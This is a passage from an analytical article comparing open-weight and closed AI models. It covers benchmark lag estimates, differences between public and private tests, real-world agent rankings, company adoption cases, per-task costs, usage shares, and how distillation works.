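| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, on CAISI's own choice of tests | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task that models can complete | 4.4 months |
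| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Progress Index | 93 days |

Epoch AI rounded its first estimate down to three months in the headline. The 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later rise to four months could easily be noise. The gap also varied widely around the average. For a while in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

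For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the year and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Averaging over all days gives a longer lag than averaging over release days alone. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the "not significantly better" criterion. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated every model's score each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This is generous to the open-weight model, which could be behind in the other 95%. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would have been six months.

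Estimates of the lag are uncertain because the underlying scores are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated Kimi K2.6's score at 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. The overlap overstates the uncertainty in the lag, since some errors shift both models' scores together and Epoch AI's method compares the models within the same resample. Even so, the scores are too uncertain to justify quoting a lag to the day.

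Mozilla based its estimate on the length of tasks models can complete, rather than on an index. It found that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones, and that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes 4.4 months, which is the estimated lag. Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction of METR's. Its doubling time for open-weight models is a reason for caution, because at only 3.9 months it would put them ahead of closed models in less than a year if both trends continued.

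Mozilla also writes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of roughly twelve hours. It fails at many shorter tasks and completes some longer ones.

*China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests, though this figure is less documented. It compares countries, but most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open-weight and closed models should be similar.

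### Public and private tests

Two models appear in several of these analyses, and their estimated lags vary with the tests used. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with closed models that were about two months old. yaroslavvb estimated its lag at 2.2 months using the Artificial Analysis index, the smallest lag in that analysis, while CAISI estimated eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months. For the same model, yaroslavvb estimated 3.4 months and CAISI about six.

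CAISI included tests that developers could not have seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 79%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test whose questions only a few outsiders may have seen, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 63%. V4 Pro was slightly ahead on all three public maths tests.

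A larger comparison from around the middle of 2026 shows the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It measures the lag as the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold on a benchmark and an open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. The lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

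The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers prepare more for the public tests. Some questions may have leaked into the training data, or the developers may have adjusted a model repeatedly to raise its score. Epoch AI considers the second explanation plausible and warns that its own estimates may therefore be too low. Neither explanation requires cheating, and a company that trains a model on many tasks resembling a benchmark will raise the model's score without seeing the questions.

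Private tests may also be unfair to open-weight models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own APIs and use other hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Bad hosting can't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on a public science test. Some "private" benchmarks are also not fully private. If closed developers have had more access to the questions than open-weight developers, those benchmarks exaggerate the lag.

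The secrecy of some tests does not fully explain CAISI's result. One of V4 Pro's worst results, 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6, came from a public set of hacking challenges that DeepSeek had left out of its own report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. I'd expect this selection to matter even if every test were public.

### Other reasons the estimates disagree

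The measured lag depends heavily on the mix of skills tested. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and maths. More weight on maths and less on hacking would have produced a shorter lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in hacking. Both lags are longer than Epoch AI's general estimate.

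CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. Part of that drop may come from a change in the areas covered, because the GLM-5.2 results cover four areas and leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 may still have been closer to the frontier than V4 Pro, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Testers also have to decide how much computation to allow a model. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model on the Progress Index at its highest-scoring effort setting, regardless of cost. CAISI capped the number of tokens a model could use on agentic tests, which might hurt a model that needs many attempts. The wording of a prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its maths tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

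Researchers can compare open models with a single closed model, the best closed model from any company, or a trend line through several closed models. They also differ over what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap rises from four months to six under its stricter rule, much closer to CAISI's estimate. Some of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, and the researchers may not disagree much about the models.

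The two analyses disagree about the trend. yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest with DeepSeek R1, only a month after V3, and has grown since. yaroslavvb's peak may be unreliable because the index scored old models on recent, difficult tests. Those models' scores cluster near the bottom, where small errors can change their order. yaroslavvb had to exclude one small model from early 2024 because the index ranked it above several clearly stronger ones.

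### When the index changes

Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026, three points behind the leader, and 44 in October. The lower score does not necessarily mean that the model got worse or that the leading models suddenly moved further ahead.

Most of the drop came from changes to the index. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 points in early August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1. In September the company revised the index twice within four days. Version 4.2 dropped a science test on which the top models were all scoring near the maximum, added harder tasks and gave more weight to questions that developers couldn't see (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 raised the share of private tests from 40% to 45%. Opus 5 scored 51 points on that version, 12 fewer than in August, though it hadn't changed either. About 12 of the 16 points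 that K3 lost therefore seem to come from the index becoming harder.

K3 was three points behind Opus 5 before the revisions and seven behind afterwards. This fits the evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, but the scoring rules could also have widened the gap. One of the new tests, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. If one model met 95% of the criteria and another met 90%, and their mistakes were independent, the first would pass about half the tasks and the second about a quarter, since each task has about 13 criteria. A five-point gap in criteria met would become a gap of about 25 points in tasks passed.

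K3's ranking fell too. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported in mid-September that K3 had dropped from third in July to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. New competitors were surely part of the reason, but the two revisions may also have contributed. K3 was still fifth on 1 September by Mozilla's count, and both revisions took place between that count and the newspaper's report.

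Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5, which changed its methodology, by the beginning of November. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Fable 5.2 65 points and K3.1 Pro 47. This 18-point gap is not directly comparable with the three-point gap of 1 September. The article mentions the change in methodology but still treats the gap as a sign that Chinese labs are falling behind. On the Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, the lag barely changed. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind at the start of December.

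Comparisons between two models are safest when both are scored on the same version of an index. For a trend over several months, an index designed to keep the same scale is much better than a series of published averages.

### What the lag leaves out

Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available closed models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. CAISI tested Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 42% for GLM-5.2. Ergo was released 238 days after Mythos Preview was announced in April, so if Mythos Preview would also have scored at least 323 on the Progress Index, Ergo was 238 days behind at release rather than 175.

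Nobody outside the labs can make the same correction for models that the labs haven't announced. If a company uses a model internally for two months before selling it, an open-weight model that seems to be three months behind is five months behind what that company has. The public comparison is the right one for a customer choosing between products, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know how far ahead the leading labs are.

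Missing data can also make open-weight models look worse. When Epoch AI made its October 2025 estimate, it didn't have enough results to score some of the newest open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It warned that the gap at that point probably looked larger than it was.

Finally, a month of lag means a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. The Progress Index may already show this. If Ergo and K3.1 Pro exactly matched the closed models that Raschka pairs them with, the closed frontier rose by 14 points in the 84 days before 1 September and by 31 in the 93 days after. A model three months behind would have trailed by about 15 points at the earlier pace and about 30 at the later one. The matches probably aren't exact, so the acceleration could be smaller or larger than this.

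The pace of progress also varies between skills. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and at that average rate a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 36 percentage points. On CAISI's maths tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so V4 Pro did almost as well there despite being eight months behind overall.

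## Whether open-weight models can do the same work, and at what cost

A company can't judge from a short lag whether an open-weight model can take over a particular job. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026, came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index when Moonshot launched it in October. In Agent Arena, a ranking drawn from people's actual work with AI agents, it came first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall, IT之家 reported.

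### How Agent Arena scores models

Agent Arena comes from Arena, the service whose users preferred Kimi K3's web pages in July. Arena looks for signs of success or failure in the record of each session rather than relying on votes. It checks whether the user confirmed that the task was done, praised the agent, complained or had to correct its course, and whether the agent's shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) produced errors. It then uses a randomised method, which it calls "causal tracing", to estimate how much better or worse than average these outcomes are with each model.

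The randomisation matters because people use different models for different tasks. If developers saved their hardest problems for Claude Opus 5.5, it might get more complaints than a weaker model that handled only easy requests. Random assignment spreads the hard tasks evenly, so the remaining differences should come from the models.

K3.1 Pro scored +5.1% across more than 17,500 long sessions, somewhat above the ranking's average of zero. Its predecessor, K3, scored +0.9%. The improvement was largest in shell commands, where the score rose from −4.5% to +7.9%. The balance of praise over complaints rose from +1.3% to +7.7%, and K3.1 Pro scored +6.5% on responding to corrections.

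Its lowest score of the four was +3.9%, on tasks that users explicitly confirmed as finished, where it trailed three other open-weight models. This measure is probably the closest to what an employer cares about, although many satisfied users presumably leave without confirming anything.

Thirteenth place may make K3.1 Pro look worse than it is. If three companies each had four better models, K3.1 Pro would be thirteenth but still ahead of every other company's models. Arena also labels its entries by effort setting (K3.1 Pro is listed as "Max"), so one closed model could take up several places. Comparing K3.1 Pro's score with the leaders' scores would be more informative than its rank.

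Even so, how a model is tested makes a big difference. According to 一色's *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも*, an article on the Chinese models inside everyday products, K3 ranked first in Arena's ranking for building complete web applications, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. But it was barely above average in Agent Arena. People voting on a finished web page see how it looks and whether it works, but they don't see the failed commands along the way or have to correct the agent themselves.

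### Where K3.1 Pro matches closed models and where it doesn't

Moonshot published its own benchmark results for K3.1 Pro, with scores for three closed models. These are some of the best and worst results. Higher scores are better on every benchmark, and all four models ran at maximum effort.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
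| GDPval-AA v2.1 (Elo) | 1846 | 1754 | 1573 | 1866 |
| SWE Marathon v1.1 | 51.7 | 45.6 | 42.5 | 46.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 70.0 | 65.6 | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 51.1 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 39.4 | 55.1 | 65.8 | 60.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 40.0 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete technical tasks by typing commands. K3.1 Pro was less than a point behind Opus 5.5 and well ahead of the other two. GDPval consists of office work from many occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets, and the version here rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that A's work beats B's is

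P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Opus 5.5's 20-point lead means its work should win about 53% of the time. A buyer would hardly notice the difference on most office tasks of this kind.

K3.1 Pro did much worse on other tests. It scored less than half as much as Opus 5.5 on Program Bench, a coding test. It was 26 points behind GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond, a selection from the very hard expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and 30 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science.

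On the full Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro had the lowest score of the four models without tools and the highest with them. It gained 19 points with tools, while the closed models gained between 4 and 8. It may know less than they do but be better at looking things up, which would be fine for most jobs because most employees can look things up too. Alternatively, some of the exam's answers may be online, and K3.1 Pro may just be better at finding them.

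The closed models are uneven as well. GPT-6 Astra led on science but came last of the four on GDPval, where DeepSeek's much smaller V4.1 Flash beat it with 1746 points. Matching the best closed model on every test is therefore a harder standard than most buyers need, because the best model differs from test to test. Switching from Astra to K3.1 Pro would apparently give a company better results on office documents, but it would give much worse results in scientific computing.

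### Why a model can do better on tests than at work

Hours after Kimi K3 became available, Axios warned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate its reliability in real work. K3's poor score for shell commands suggests that the warning was right.

The first is training aimed at the skills that tests measure. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a large amount of extra reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas of work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training software strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, which are also the easiest to turn into a benchmark. Skills that are hard to score, such as noticing that a request is a bad idea, get less training and less testing. Distillation could have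 a similar effect, because the new model learns only what the other model's outputs cover.

The Terminal-Bench results fit this explanation. The main test is on its fourth version, so developers have had a long time to prepare for tasks like it, while the science test is at version 0.1. Three open-weight models scored much lower on the science test than on the main one: K3.1 Pro by 28 points, V4.1 Flash by 27 and GLM-5.3 by 34. Opus 5.5 scored only 3 points lower, and Astra scored 10 points higher. But Fable 5.1 scored 18 points lower, and the open-weight models may be weak at science, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

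K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on all five of Moonshot's internal tests for which the company gave both scores, but on only 16 of the 37 tests from elsewhere. Counting wins is crude, but five out of five is what one would expect if Moonshot wrote tests for the things it was trying to improve. Writing tests that way is sensible when developing a model, but it makes them a poor basis for comparing the model with a competitor's.

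Scores at maximum effort can also overstate how well a model performs in ordinary use. At that setting, a model may try several approaches and check its work repeatedly before it answers. A developer who has to wait for each answer and pay for each token may choose a lower setting and get worse results than those in the table. This doesn't explain K3.1 Pro's thirteenth place, however, because Agent Arena also tested it at maximum effort.

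Long tasks are probably a bigger problem. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time, and one that gets 98% right finishes it 82% of the time. On a 100-step task, those success rates fall to 37% and 13%. Real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but a weakness that hardly shows in a short test can still make a model frustrating to use over a whole day.

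K3.1 Pro does well on some long tasks. It had the best score of the four models on SWE Marathon, and on an internal long-horizon coding test it beat both Claude models but lost to Astra. Its shell commands also improved sharply in real sessions, so at least some of Moonshot's extra training carried over to actual use.

Some users have found open-weight models good enough to switch to them completely. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars, 一色 reported, citing CNBC. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, the model's daily token use on the cloud platform Vercel grew about 27-fold in a week, and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. Harpreet Arora, who runs Vercel's infrastructure for agents, said that customers had started using the cheapest adequate model for tasks that don't need the best one.

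A week of rapid growth mostly shows that people were curious. Lindy's move is stronger evidence, since a company that sells an assistant would soon hear from its customers if the assistant got worse. But Lindy is only one company, and it has an obvious interest in saying the switch went well.

### Three companies that switched some of their work

The most detailed cases come from a joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees began the investigation in April and published their report on 20 November. They asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for documents and briefings, and reviewed the companies' internal evaluations of models.

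The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so the cases can show that replacement is possible but not how common it is. The chairmen were warning about dependence on China, which gave them a reason to stress how widespread the models are, while the companies had a reason to play it down. According to the summary of the findings in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), all three companies said that they choose models on performance, cost, latency (how long a user waits for an answer) and flexibility, and that Chinese open-weight models compete on each of these.

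#### Airbnb

Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls each day.

Summaries are well suited to a cheaper model because they are short and similar, and a clumsy sentence does little harm. Small savings also add up at Airbnb's volume. A model that costs one cent less per summary would save the company $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year.

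Besides cost, Airbnb cited flexibility, which it told the committees was "limited" with proprietary models and "full" with open-weight ones. It runs Qwen on American servers, which the committees said substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

These models do only a small part of Airbnb's AI work, though. Airbnb said in a statement obtained by Reuters and carried in etnet's *華府擬強制美企披露中國AI使用情況* (2026) that the vast majority of its AI work uses US models. It didn't say whether it was counting requests, spending or something else, which matters because a quarter of a million summaries a day may involve a lot of requests but very little spending.

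#### DoorDash

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from six or more developers in China. It had approved 25 families of Chinese models and put them to "non-trivial" use, which meant each had cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, since all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000, less than many software engineers earn in a year. The number of families is better evidence that DoorDash tries many models than that it relies heavily on any of them.

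DoorDash's code reviewer is the best-documented example. It sends easier work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Fable 5. In the company's own test, DashBench, this pair did better and cost less than DoorDash's previous combination of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*.

The test is encouraging, but DoorDash changed both models at once. Fable 5 was newer and stronger than Opus 4.8, so it may account for the whole improvement in quality, while Kimi accounts for much of the saving. To isolate Kimi's contribution, DoorDash would have to compare Kimi and Fable 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5. Still, Kimi evidently did the easier work well enough not to cancel out the gain.

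This kind of routing also needs a way to decide which tasks are easy. If a hard problem goes to the cheap model, the mistake may cost more than routing saves on many easy ones. Code review is a lower-risk place to try it because human engineers usually check the code too.

Switching back would be easy in most cases. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months. This suggests that the models are largely interchangeable for simple tasks, and that the surrounding software ties a company to a particular model. Removing a closed model from the same system would presumably take just as long.

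Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that companies will always ignore security and safety in pursuit of a lower initial cost (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash, however, told the committees that it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, and uses several overlapping safeguards. Those precautions also cost money, which a comparison of token prices leaves out.

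#### Anysphere

Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, went much further than the other two. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model that it advertised as having frontier-level ability. Within a day, a developer found an identifier for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's API traffic. Anysphere then acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on K2.5, and Aman Sanger, one of its founders, said it had been a mistake not to disclose this at the start.

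Anysphere used K2.5 again for Composer 2.5 in May, and this time disclosed it. Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7.

It is hard to say how much of Composer's quality comes from Kimi. According to 一色, about 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training, including reinforcement learning. If the remaining 15% was Moonshot's original training, Anysphere saved a fairly small share of the computing bill. It mainly gained a working base model, without having to collect trillions of tokens of training data or learn how to train a very large model from scratch. Composer is therefore good evidence that an open-weight model can be the base for a competitive product, but weaker evidence that K2.5 could have done the same work without the additional training.

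Anysphere has since told the committees that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, Mint reported. The company didn't commit to dropping them, and it didn't cite quality or price as a reason. By then it also had an alternative in Grok, which Cursor had been helping to train. SpaceX, which develops Grok, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. A company with a large in-house model has less need for someone else's, regardless of geopolitics.

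### What a task costs

The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That is the upper limit of the difference in list prices, and the investigation didn't examine the cost of running a model on one's own hardware, as Uren points out. To compare two models properly, a buyer needs to know the price per token, the number of tokens each model uses on a task, and the cost of hosting.

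Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol can be compared because prices and test results are available for both. According to Notebookcheck, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens for K3, or $0.30 if its servers had already processed them, and $15 per million output tokens. Although K3 has open weights, its price was the same as that of Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, and three to four times that of Moonshot's previous model.

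A million tokens of input and a million of output cost $18 with K3 and $35 with Sol. Per token, then, Sol was nearly twice as expensive. But in Artificial Analysis's tests, the average task cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with Sol, a difference of only 11%. K3 must have used more tokens. Assuming that both models had the same mix of input and output, and ignoring the discount for repeated input,

K3's tokens / Sol's tokens ≈ (35 / 18) ÷ (1.04 / 0.94) ≈ 1.76

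K3's list price was almost 50% lower, but it used roughly 75% more tokens per task, so each task cost only about 10% less.

Hosting K3 privately replaces the price per token with a fixed bill. Hyperstack's cluster of 32 Nvidia H100s cost $64 an hour. At the API's cost of $0.94 per task, $64 buys 68 tasks. A company that rents the cluster all year therefore breaks even at about 600,000 tasks a year, or 68 an hour around the clock. Even if the entire $0.94 paid for output tokens, that rate would require only about 1,200 tokens a second in total, which such a cluster can probably manage by processing many requests at once.

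Most companies don't have an even workload. If all the work arrives in a 40-hour week and the cluster sits idle the rest of the time, the company needs about 290 tasks per working hour to break even. Paying two engineers $200,000 each to keep the system running would raise the break-even point to roughly a million tasks a year. Airbnb's support centre could easily reach that volume, although it uses smaller models that need less hardware. A law firm with 50 employees probably couldn't, and would do better to pay a hosting company by the token.

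There is also the cost of failure. An open-weight model is cheaper overall only as long as

extra failure rate < saving per task / cost of fixing a failure

K3 cost 10 cents less per task than Sol, a difference so small that reliability matters much more than price. If each failure takes $5 worth of someone's time to fix, the saving disappears once K3 fails on two more tasks per hundred than Sol.

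The calculation is very different for the cheapest models. Suppose a closed model costs $1 per task, and an open-weight model costs a thirtieth as much per token but uses twice as many tokens. The open-weight model then costs about 7 cents per task, a saving of 93 cents. If each failure costs $5, it can fail on up to 18 more tasks per hundred and still be cheaper overall. If each failure costs $50, which is plausible when an engineer has to find a subtle bug, it can fail on only one more. This is probably the main reason companies have been quick to give these models summaries and simple code review, and much slower to give them their hardest work.

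Some cheap models also do well on quality. GLM-5.2 cost $5.80 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, against $30 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the two were practically tied in Arena's web application ranking, at 1599 and 1597. K3's results in Agent Arena are a reason to test GLM-5.2 before choosing it for that job, because users' votes may be a poor guide to success at work.

### How much work has moved

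On OpenRouter, 60% of the tokens that American users requested in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the House investigation. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens* reported that open-weight models had handled only about a third of all tokens on the service as recently as late 2025, and that the seven most-used models there now all have open weights, by Mozilla's count. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* calculated that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic, so free trials don't explain much of this use.

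But people use OpenRouter because they want to choose between many models, so they are unusually likely to switch to a cheaper one. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through a large cloud provider, and OpenRouter's figures don't include that usage. OpenAI's models have not been the most used on OpenRouter in any month, presumably because most OpenAI customers buy directly from the company.

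OpenRouter is also fairly small. Its traffic grew about 18-fold in 11 months, to more than 380 trillion tokens a month. That is around 12 trillion a day, less than a third of what the hosting company Fireworks processed in August.

OpenRouter also misses open-weight models that companies run themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use of these models doesn't appear in any developer's sales either. The House committees warned that spending through services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. That is true of the total amount, but the 60% *share* isn't necessarily too low, because OpenRouter also misses direct sales of closed models, which are probably larger.

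Downloads are another possible measure. The committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. Download counts don't show how much each model is used, since a single download could be an engineer's afternoon trial or the copy a company uses to serve millions of customers.

Vercel publishes token and spending data for its AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter. Open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens in August, up from 13% in April, but accounted for only 14% of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Based on these shares, customers paid on average nearly eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones. Anthropic received 64% of all spending.

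Open-weight models had taken over most of the work on this service by volume, but very little by revenue. Neither volume nor revenue directly measures value. If a company moves a job from a closed model to an open-weight one at a tenth of the price, with equally good results, spending on that job falls by 90% even though its value is the same. But customers who continue to pay eight times as much per token for closed models, on a platform where switching is easy, must think they are getting something extra for the money.

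Closed companies also kept some of the customers who wanted cheaper models by selling them cheaper closed ones. Fable 5's share of spending on the Gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and nine in ten of the teams that had been using it cut back. More of them moved to Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token, than to any other model. Other customers moved to a more expensive model. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September at twice Sol's price per token, it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models within two days.

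Large companies mostly seem to mix open and closed models. Mozilla found that 73% of large enterprises use closed models and 57% use open ones. If both figures refer to the same group of companies, at least 30% must use both, as DoorDash does, giving easy coding tasks to Kimi and hard ones to Claude.

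## Why open-weight models follow closely, and whether they will go on doing so

DoorDash can keep running Kimi K2.6 for years, but the case for planning around open-weight models also depends on better ones continuing to arrive a few months behind the closed frontier. Their pace so far is somewhat surprising, given how little computing power their developers have. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of a lab's computing goes into experiments, so a lab with less of it trains smaller models and also learns more slowly which ideas work.

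A tenfold gap in computing doesn't have to mean a long delay, because the leaders themselves had far less computing quite recently. Suppose the effective computing behind the best models (the chips, multiplied by the gains from better methods) grows tenfold every year. A lab with less of it is then behind by

lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(gap)

so a tenfold gap is worth 12 months. If the follower finds a shortcut that saves two-thirds of the computing, the gap falls to 3.3 and the lag to a little over six months. The growth rate is an assumption that keeps the sums easy, and slower growth would make all of these lags longer.

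Epoch AI points out that a shortcut helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both can use it, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold.

### Copying, size and efficiency

Developers who follow others know what is possible and often roughly how to do it. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, in some cases using several times less computing power for training. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although public information about it was limited.

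Chinese labs also publish a lot and build on each other's work. Lambert traces one example in his newsletter, Interconnects. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so longer texts take much more computation. Gated DeltaNet, a design from late 2024 that academics did much to develop, instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and updates it with each new token. Moonshot developed a close variant, Kimi Delta Attention, and was using it in Kimi K3 by mid-2026. Alibaba's latest Qwen models use a related design.

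But closed labs can read the same papers, and they also have internal ones that the Chinese labs can't read. Researchers move between companies in both directions. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods comes close to making up for a tenfold difference. A lab that understood a rival's new method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

K3 improved partly because of its size. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet, and Mowshowitz puts it at the upper end of the plausible sizes for Claude Opus. He thinks many of K3's gains came from its size, and that Moonshot won't be able to make another such jump for a while.

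Moonshot also says that K3's design, training methods and data together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier, so K3 should need about 40% as much computing as K2 to reach a given level. Moonshot compared K3 only with its own older model, so the figure doesn't show whether it gained on other labs. By the formula above, the improvement would have been worth nearly five months if the closed labs had stood still that year, but they also made progress.

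Lambert thinks that Chinese labs get more out of their money. Catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, because the leader has already paid to try most of the approaches that fail. Chinese labs also had fewer customers to serve, which left more of their chips free for training. That advantage shrinks when a model becomes popular, as Moonshot found when it had to stop taking new K3 subscribers.

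### How distillation works

Distillation is the shortcut that most clearly favours the follower, because only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. The developer collects prompts that exercise a skill, such as fixing bugs in unfamiliar code, and sends them to the stronger model through its API.
2. It throws out the bad answers. For code, it can run tests. For a report or a plan, it usually needs another model to do the grading.
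3. It trains its own model to reproduce the answers that are left.

In the last step, the training software adjusts the weights to lower

loss = −[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₙ)]

where P(t₁) is the probability that the developer's model gives to the first token of the stronger model's answer, P(t₂) the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. This is ordinary training on text, except that another model wrote the text. Strictly speaking, distillation means learning from all of the stronger model's probabilities, including those for tokens it didn't choose. Outsiders usually get only the text, which carries less information.

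A developer can also use the stronger model to score its own model's answers during reinforcement learning. The developer's model then learns from its own attempts instead of imitating the stronger model's answers.

Neither method needs much data by the standards of AI training. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The savings in computing are harder to estimate. To reach a given score on one maths benchmark, models distilled from R1 needed hundreds of times less computing, or possibly less still, but on a science benchmark they needed only several times less. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the saving over a broad range of skills is several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

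Small models also can't learn everything a larger model can teach them. R1 scored 71.5% on the science benchmark, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

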